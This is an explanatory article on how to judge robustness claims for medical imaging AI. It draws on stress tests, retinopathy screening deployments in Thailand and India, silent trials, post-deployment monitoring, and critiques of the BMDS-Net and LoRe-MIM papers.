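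Two of the copies also had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The evidence from D'Amour and colleagues' skin-disease classifier is weaker. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between the ten copies than overall accuracy did, but only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would easily produce (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests isn't very surprising, and the researchers call these results exploratory.

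In stress tests on everyday photographs, the accuracy of 50 copies of one network had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated photographs, compared with 0.1 points on clean ones.

### Earlier evidence from photographs and edited X-rays

Researchers already had reason in 2020 to doubt tests that use simple perturbations. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that recognise objects in everyday photographs. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, contained new photographs that other researchers had collected to reproduce the original test set. Every ordinary model did worse on the new set, but models that were more accurate on the original set were also more accurate on the new one, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear.

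Because of this pattern, a good score on the new photographs may only mean that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original photographs, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β is the accuracy on the new ones that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach. If models with 80% on the original set usually get 68% on the new one and a particular model gets 70%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

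Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, including brightness and blur, predicted robustness to real changes better than the average across corruptions did, but none did so consistently. These figures don't transfer to medicine, where the change may be a new scanner rather than a new set of photographs, but they make it less likely that the weak result for simple perturbations on chest X-rays was due to chance.

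Medical imaging researchers have also used generated test images. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to edit one part of a chest X-ray while protecting another. For example, it removed a collapsed lung from the image but kept the chest drain used to treat it. Drains without a collapsed lung were rare in the data, with only 16 cases in the real test set, and editing produced 628.

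| Edit | Model with a suspected weakness, real and edited images | Sturdier model, real and edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Remove signs of COVID-19, keep the hospital's markers | 99.1% and 5.5% accuracy | 74.4% and 76.0% accuracy |
| Remove the collapsed lung, keep the drain | 93.3% and 17.9% accuracy | 93.7% and 81.7% accuracy |
| Add a pacemaker, keep the lung outline | 97.4 and 85.0 Dice | 95.5 and 87.3 Dice |

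The COVID-19 classifier was trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. It still called nearly all the images positive after the signs of disease were removed, so it must have relied mostly on other differences between the sources. The more robust model did about as well on the edited images as on the real ones, so flaws in the editing can't explain the classifier's sharp drop in performance.

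The control is less reassuring for the pacemaker, because both models' scores fell substantially (by 12.4 and 8.2 points) and imperfect edits could have caused some of that loss. Pérez-García and colleagues caution that a drop on edited images doesn't necessarily indicate real-world performance. They didn't compare the size of the drops with results on matched real images, but Stammel and colleagues later did.

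### Why simple stress tests are still worth running

A test that poorly predicts the average loss at the next hospital can still be good at finding faults. D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as an attempt to disprove a definite statement about the model. An example would be "a 10% change in brightness never changes the diagnosis". One readable X-ray on which the diagnosis changes disproves this, and the developer can examine that image to try to find the cause. Even if 500 X-rays pass, the diagnosis may still change on the next one.

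Simple tests are also easy to repeat. When a vendor releases a new version of its model, a tester can run it on the same degraded images and see which answers have changed. Testing on real images from a new hospital takes more work, because someone has to obtain permission, transfer the data and establish the right diagnoses. Testing on generated images requires a large generator and enough scans to train it.

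Taori and colleagues say their results shouldn't be an argument for giving up research on artificial corruptions. The mistake is to use a corruption test result to forecast performance in clinical use. For example, there is almost no evidence that a model whose sensitivity fell by 2 points under blur will also lose about 2 points on a new scanner. But if the model misses a tumour when the image is slightly blurred, that failure is worth fixing even without a forecast.

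### What tests on real images missed in Thailand

Even a test on real images from the country where a model will be used can leave out the images that cause problems in clinical use. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a retinopathy model on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. The test could therefore measure the model's performance on clear photographs, but not how often nurses would manage to take them.

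In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system at 11 Thai clinics by observing and interviewing nurses. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. The news site Fudzilla reported that the system, which was designed to refuse images below a set quality, rejected more than a fifth of them because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* also reports problems caused by slow internet connections.

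Rejected photographs reduce the share of disease that the model detects on the day, as refusals do in a stress test. What happens to patients whose photographs are rejected depends on whether the clinic can take another or arrange a specialist appointment.

The model remained accurate in clinical use. In a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* found 94.7% accuracy for disease that threatens sight between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study shows how the model performed under close supervision.

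### Results after 600,000 patients in India

The most informative recent evidence from routine use is *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It evaluated ARDA, a retinopathy system from Google and its sister company Verily that had by then screened about 600,000 patients in southern India. The researchers randomly sampled roughly 400 images each quarter from 2019 to 2023, drawing from all users of the system, and three ophthalmologists graded each image. The published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites.

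ARDA's sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease got one. For the wider group of sight-threatening conditions, 3.7% of patients with disease got no referral. Brant and colleagues consider the results similar to those of earlier studies of ARDA, including the prospective one in Thailand.

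However, the accuracy figures exclude photographs that were too poor to grade or on which the ophthalmologists couldn't agree. ARDA judged 20.9% of the photographs ungradable for retinopathy, and the ophthalmologists 13.1%. Ungradable photographs were more common in patients over 60 (32.5%) than in younger patients (14.9%). ARDA's settings favour accuracy over giving every patient a result, and a clinic with many older patients should expect more repeat photographs and referrals. Google employees were among the authors, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable.

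*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Chinese national system that also performed reasonably well on a large scale, with a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 92.5% in a study of 47,000 patients. Retinal screening may be an unusually favourable case, since the disease is visible in the photograph and experts can check the system's answer straight away.

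A tool can be accurate in clinical use without improving patients' outcomes. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence on AI for retinal images comes from accuracy studies rather than trials of patient outcomes. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a news article on the Thai clinics, reports that US and European approval rules focus mainly on accuracy and don't explicitly require a tool to improve outcomes. AI for breast screening has stronger evidence, from the randomised MASAI trial.

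### What a local silent trial adds

In a silent trial, the software processes new patients' images as they arrive, but the clinicians treating those patients don't see its results, so a serious error can't harm anyone. The hospital later compares the results with the diagnoses. The images come from the hospital's current scanners and include the poor ones if nobody removes them. The trial also counts refusals, failed transfers and delays, which a test on stored images usually misses.

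*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in northern India. The team ran commercial products on photographs of 250 people with diabetes without changing their routine care. A trained optometrist took the photographs, and the team set up a dark room at one of the two sites to improve the images, so conditions were probably better than in an ordinary clinic.

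The three products that completed the test had specificities ranging from 14% to 96%. One flagged 446 of 500 eyes, although the human grader found retinopathy in only 133. A fourth product, which had FDA approval, left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity. A clinic can discover problems this large without testing thousands of patients, and finding them before buying a product could keep it from referring almost everyone.

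The team chose the product with 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and the company spent four months adapting it. At a community health centre, the adapted product found 79% of the disease that needed referral, with a specificity of 98%. But it missed macular oedema, a swelling that can damage central vision, in 25 of the 34 eyes that had it. The earlier test could not have revealed this because it scored only whether retinopathy was present. The product also accepted 46 of the 50 eyes whose photographs the human graders considered unreadable, which is the opposite of the problem in Thailand.

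A silent trial can't show what happens once people act on the results. In the health centre, using the product led to 64 referrals. The researchers reached 28 of these patients by phone, and only nine had followed the advice. Five of the nine had gone to facilities without eye care. Patients' reasons for not following the advice included the harvest season and lack of family support, which a better model would not change.

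Rare diseases also make silent trials slow. If 5 in 1,000 women at a breast-screening service have cancer, a trial with 10,000 women includes about 50 cancers. If the model finds 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is still 79% to 96%. The service may also have to wait years to count all the cancers, because some that both the model and the radiologists miss aren't found until the next screening round.

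### Monitoring when diagnoses arrive late

After deployment, a hospital can keep checking the model with a control chart. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes how the chart plots a measure such as weekly sensitivity and raises an alarm when the measure moves outside its normal range. A narrower range catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

Such charts work best when the right answer is known soon after the prediction. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* therefore describes them as unsuitable for breast cancer detection, and instead compares the distribution of the AI's current results with a well-understood reference distribution. This monitoring needs no diagnoses and could quickly reveal a software update that raises or lowers every score, like the simulated mammography update in the experiments by Roschewitz and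 colleagues.

Monitoring only the number of scans a model flags can miss a serious failure. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of every 10,000 mammograms, including 45 of the 50 with cancer. Chance alone would usually keep the number flagged between about 910 and 1,090. An update then makes small tumours look fainter, and the model flags only 25 of the 50 cancers. The total falls to 980, well within the normal range, although the model now misses 25 cancers instead of 5.

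Biopsies of the women called back would reveal false alarms within weeks, but missed cancers take much longer to appear. A hospital can therefore track positive predictive value almost immediately, but its sensitivity figures are always out of date. *TRIAGE* recommends combining indirect signals, such as changes in predicted risk, with periodic tests on data from new patients, and monitoring each patient group separately.

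Another approach is to check whether the images themselves have changed. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three ways to do this on 130,486 retinal photographs. The best one needs no diagnoses and trains a second network to distinguish the original test images from recent ones. If the network can do this better than chance on images it hasn't trained on, the two sets must differ.

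Koch and colleagues simulated several changes in the patients or photographs. The table shows how many images from each period the detection method needed, how often it detected the change with that many images, and how well their retinopathy classifier performed on the new images. The classifier's overall sensitivity was 66%.

| New images contain only | Images for training and testing | Changes detected | Classifier's sensitivity |
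|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of merely adequate quality | 500 and 500 | 100% | 66% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 and 500 | 100% | 82% |
| Women | 30,000 and 500 | 79% | 66% |
| Unreadable photographs | 100 and 50 | 100% | Not measurable |

The detection rate reflects how different the images look rather than how much the change harms performance. The method always detected the shift to photographs of adequate quality, which left sensitivity the same. It also always detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases, which raised sensitivity but slightly lowered specificity, from 98% to 96%. Koch and colleagues stress that a detected shift doesn't necessarily mean worse performance.

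They set the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a hospital that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year, and more if it tested several scanners separately. A hospital that finds a real change may also have no one obvious to report it to. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events has no way to record a change in a model's inputs, because the change isn't itself an adverse event.

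After an alarm, the hospital still has to find out what changed and whether it matters. Experts can grade a sample of new retinal photographs within days and compare the model's sensitivity on them with its earlier sensitivity. For mammograms, a second reading can find some of the missed cancers, but others will appear only with time, so the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the model before it knows how many cancers were missed.

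## Judging a published robustness claim step by step

BMDS-Net is a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI. Its developers tested it with noise, missing scans and uncertainty estimates in a single paper, which makes it a good worked example. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *BMDS-Net*, started from Swin UNETR, an existing transformer network for segmentation, and added three parts:

- A fusion module that adjusts the strength of each of the four MRI sequences (T1, T1 with contrast, T2 and FLAIR) before the main network processes them.
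- Decoder supervision, which is extra feedback during training for the part of the network that draws the outlines.
- A final layer with random weights. Running it 20 times gives 20 slightly different outlines, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

The scans came from BraTS 2021, a public collection of 1,251 cases from a yearly segmentation contest. Zhou and colleagues split them at random into 80% for training, 15% for validation and 5% for testing. These are the Dice scores, averaged over the whole tumour, its core and the part that takes up contrast:

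| Input | Swin UNETR | With fusion only | With decoder supervision only | BMDS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sequences | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| All four, with noise | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Without FLAIR | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.881 |
| Without contrast T1 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Without T1 | 0.768 | 0.752 | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| Without T2 | 0.364 | 0.353 | 0.369 | 0.388 |

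### Could the noise have affected any model?

Zhou and colleagues report limited degradation under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is true of BMDS-Net. But plain Swin UNETR didn't lose any performance either, so the test can't show that BMDS-Net's added parts protect against noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, concluding that noise at this level didn't materially affect any of the models.

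The noise was probably too weak. The researchers had rescaled each sequence to a standard deviation of 1, so if they added the noise of 0.1 afterwards, it was only a tenth of the normal variation in brightness. If the swollen tissue around a tumour is 1.5 units brighter than healthy tissue, this noise barely obscures the difference in a single voxel, and averaging over a cube of 27 voxels cuts the noise to about 0.02.

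Stronger noise can harm this kind of model. *Robustness of Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2019) describes a significant decline in every model tested on BraTS 2018 scans with added Gaussian noise. That noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, which sounds milder than the noise in the BMDS-Net test, but the two figures are comparable only if both teams scaled brightness the same way. A more informative test of BMDS-Net would increase the noise until Swin UNETR's score fell by, say, 0.05, and then compare the two models at that level.

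### Does a blank sequence resemble an incomplete scan?

The claim about missing sequences has better support. BMDS-Net scored highest of the four models whichever sequence was missing. Zhou and colleagues also tested the fusion module and decoder supervision separately, which many developers don't do. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers often credit a new component with a gain that came from something else. They removed the "Mamba" layers from a published model named after them, and the model's performance didn't change. In the separate tests of BMDS-Net, the fusion module alone did worse than Swin UNETR when T1 or T2 was missing.

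The reason may lie in how the module works. If X is the input, it calculates

$$X_{\text{fused}} = X + \alpha\,(X \odot M)$$

where M is a weight between 0 and 1 for every voxel of every sequence, ⊙ means voxel-by-voxel multiplication, and α is a number that the network learns, starting from 0. Zhou and colleagues simulated a missing sequence by filling it with zeros, and zeros stay zeros in this formula. The module can therefore strengthen the remaining sequences but can't restore what the missing one would have shown.

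But every patient in the test had all four sequences, so the test simulates a lost file better than it simulates a patient who can't have contrast. It also covers only 4 of the 14 possible incomplete sets of sequences.

Studies of routine scans come closer to clinical use. In *Robust Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Glioblastoma on Routine Clinical MRI Scans*, just over half of the hospital scans lacked at least one of the secondary sequences. The models with the most training data, which were also trained with sequences left out, reached a median Dice of about 0.85 on both complete and incomplete scans. Pemberton, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences*, also compared three models on real incomplete scans. Zhou and colleagues trained BMDS-Net only on complete scans and say that leaving out sequences during training could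 make it more robust.

BMDS-Net lost only 0.034 without contrast T1, compared with 0.119 without ordinary T1 and 0.514 without T2. The small loss without contrast T1 needs an explanation, because *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* uses that sequence as the reference for marking the part of a tumour that takes up contrast, and *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* treats missing contrast T1 as a common clinical problem. The network may depend that heavily on T2, but a reader would want separate scores for the three tumour regions and confirmation that the software read the four sequences in the expected order.

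The absolute score matters too. BMDS-Net's largest gain over Swin UNETR was 0.024, on scans without T2, but its Dice score there was 0.388, which is too low to be useful. If the model and the expert outlined equal volumes, less than 40% of each outline would overlap with the other. Zhou and colleagues call this degradation severe. A hospital would be better off if the software refused such scans.

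### Are the gains larger than the variation between training runs?

On complete scans, BMDS-Net's Dice was 0.0014 higher than Swin UNETR's for the whole tumour, 0.0013 lower for the core and 0.0046 higher for the part that takes up contrast. Zhou and colleagues also retrained BMDS-Net with different starting values for α, which gives a rough idea of how much such scores vary:

| Starting value of α | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
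|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.9293 | 0.9255 | 0.9293 | 0.9281 | 0.9262 |

These scores differ by up to 0.0038, more than twice the whole-tumour gain. At a starting value of 0.5, BMDS-Net would have scored below Swin UNETR's 0.9279. Zhou and colleagues see a peak at 1.0, but the score drops as the starting value increases from 0 to 0.5 and then rises again, which looks more like chance than a real effect of the setting.

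BraTS is also a poor data set for telling good models apart. Isensee and colleagues tested 19 methods on it, and 17 of them had average Dice scores between 90.2% and 91.5%. MedNeXt, a convolutional network, came first with 91.5%, but its three scores in the BMDS-Net paper average only 88.3%. The two teams split the data differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Zhou and colleagues may not have got MedNeXt to perform as well as it can.

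The gains are larger when a sequence is missing, ranging from 0.004 to 0.024. The paper reports the spread of scores between patients, but judging these gains requires the spread of the differences between the two models' scores on each patient. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.15 across the roughly 188 validation patients, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.020 without contrast T1 would run from about 0 to 0.04. That interval wouldn't include the variation between training runs, which could well be larger with a missing sequence than on complete scans. The photograph classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues tested varied far more between training runs on pixelated images than on clean ones.

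The results therefore support only the claim that the trained BMDS-Net did better on average than the trained Swin UNETR when one sequence was blank. To show that the design caused the difference, the researchers would need to train each network several times.

### Did anyone check calibration where it might fail?

BMDS-Net had a calibration error of 0.0037, compared with 0.0152 for Swin UNETR and 0.0035 for an ensemble of three Swin UNETR networks. Training it took about 1.2 times as much compute as training a single network, while the ensemble took three times as much. Nearly matching the calibration of an ensemble, which is a demanding comparison, with 60% less compute is a useful result.

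It's less clear that the random final layer produced the result, because BMDS-Net also differs from Swin UNETR in architecture. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as a property of the whole system. They could have tested BMDS-Net without the random layer, or applied temperature scaling to Swin UNETR, which takes almost no extra work.

The calibration error may also be this low largely because easy background voxels bring down the average. If the model were perfectly calibrated on 95% of voxels, all far from the tumour, an overall error of 0.0037 would mean an error of 0.074 on the other 5%, where the outline is drawn.

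The bigger gap is that each method has only one calibration figure, with none for noisy or incomplete scans, where a doctor most needs a warning. Without T2, the model's outlines are mostly wrong, so if its confidence stayed the same, it would be badly overconfident. The random layer might not help, because all 20 outlines come from the same internal features and could all contain the same mistake.

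There is evidence that BMDS-Net is well calibrated on average on BraTS scans, but Zhou and colleagues haven't yet measured whether its uncertainty is highest where the outline is wrong. They name this as the next step.

### Did any test patients come from outside the training source?

The training and validation scans came from a random split of the same collection. The reported results come from the validation scans, not from the 5% (about 63 cases) set aside for testing. If the developers used the validation scans to choose between versions of the model, those results will be somewhat too favourable.

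Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on BraTS 2020 but retrained the models on it, so this tests the training method, not the finished model. BMDS-Net had the highest average Dice of the five variants there. On complete BraTS 2021 scans, the version with decoder supervision alone scored 0.906 and BMDS-Net scored 0.902. Zhou and colleagues suggest that hospitals that always have all four sequences might prefer the simpler version.

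They also state that both collections follow the same annotation conventions, and that scans are still needed from hospitals with other scanners and from patients with other treatment histories. BMDS-Net is known to sometimes mislabel the cavity left by surgery as dead tumour tissue.

### How the answers change for LoRe-MIM

LoRe-MIM is a way to train a network on PET/CT scans without labels. PET shows how active tissue is, and CT shows the anatomy. Bhattacharya, Wagle and colleagues (2026), in *LoRe-MIM*, hid blocks of each scan or replaced them with the matching block from the other type of image, and the network learned to restore the originals. They then used the network's features to classify three-dimensional patches as cancer or not, and compared them with features from two other pretrained networks. These are the AUCs:

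| Test patches | LoRe-MIM | DINOv3 | ResNet50-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.712 |
| With noise | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| PET and CT misaligned | 0.765 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| Without CT | 0.698 | 0.650 | 0.622 |
| Without PET | 0.600 | 0.534 | 0.535 |

LoRe-MIM had the highest AUC in every row, and Bhattacharya and colleagues describe its features as robust. But noise lowered its AUC by 0.021 and DINOv3's by 0.003, so LoRe-MIM was more accurate than DINOv3 but not more robust. ResNet50-3D's AUC rose by 0.015 with noise and by 0.021 with misalignment. Neither change should make cancer easier to recognise, so differences of that size may be due to chance, and the paper has no confidence intervals or repeated runs to help rule that out. The comparison also slightly favours LoRe-MIM, because the researchers report test results for features from five stages of its decoder and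 used the best stage for the robustness tests.

The misalignment test has a clear clinical motive, since patients move and breathe between the PET and the CT. The researchers rotated the CT by up to 5 degrees and shifted it by up to 2 voxels sideways and front to back. They didn't shift it from head to foot, although breathing moves the liver and the base of the lungs mainly in that direction.

LoRe-MIM's lead is larger when an image is missing, at about 0.05 without CT and 0.07 without PET, but it had been trained to fill in blanked-out blocks of PET/CT scans, and the other two networks had no such training on PET/CT. The test without CT is also easier than a real case would be, because scanners use the CT to correct the PET image, and blanking the CT afterwards leaves that correction in place. Without PET, an AUC of 0.600 is close to guessing, so here too the software should not give a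 prediction.

The evidence from outside data is better for tumour outlining. After further training for this task, the network was tested on Deep-PSMA, 200 scans from 100 patients that played no part in training. The best version had a Dice of 0.613, compared with 0.547 for the same network without LoRe-MIM and 0.561 for nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation method. It found 75.9% of the individual tumours, barely more than nnU-Net's 75.7%. The noise, misalignment and missing-image tests covered only the patch classifier, on scans from a familiar source, so it is unknown how accurate the outlines would be under the same conditions. The paper includes no uncertainty estimates and makes no claim about them.

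### Questions for any paper

| Question | Answer that strengthens the claim | Answer that leaves it unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Did the degradation harm an ordinary model? | Yes, and the new model lost less | No model changed, or there was no comparison |
| Who lacked the missing input? | Patients who really went without it | Patients who had every scan, with one blanked out |
| Is the remaining performance good enough to use? | It meets a minimum set in advance | It only beats a baseline that also failed |
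| Is the gain larger than chance? | Several training runs per model, and an interval for the difference | One run each, or a gain smaller than the effect of a minor setting |
| Had the models practised on the test conditions? | All of them had, or none had | Only the new one had |
| Where did the researchers check the uncertainty estimates? | On degraded and outside data, against actual errors | On clean, familiar images only |
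| Where did the test patients come from? | A hospital that contributed nothing to training or tuning | A random split of the training source |
| Do all the tests concern the same model and task? | Yes | The stress test covers one task and the outside data another |
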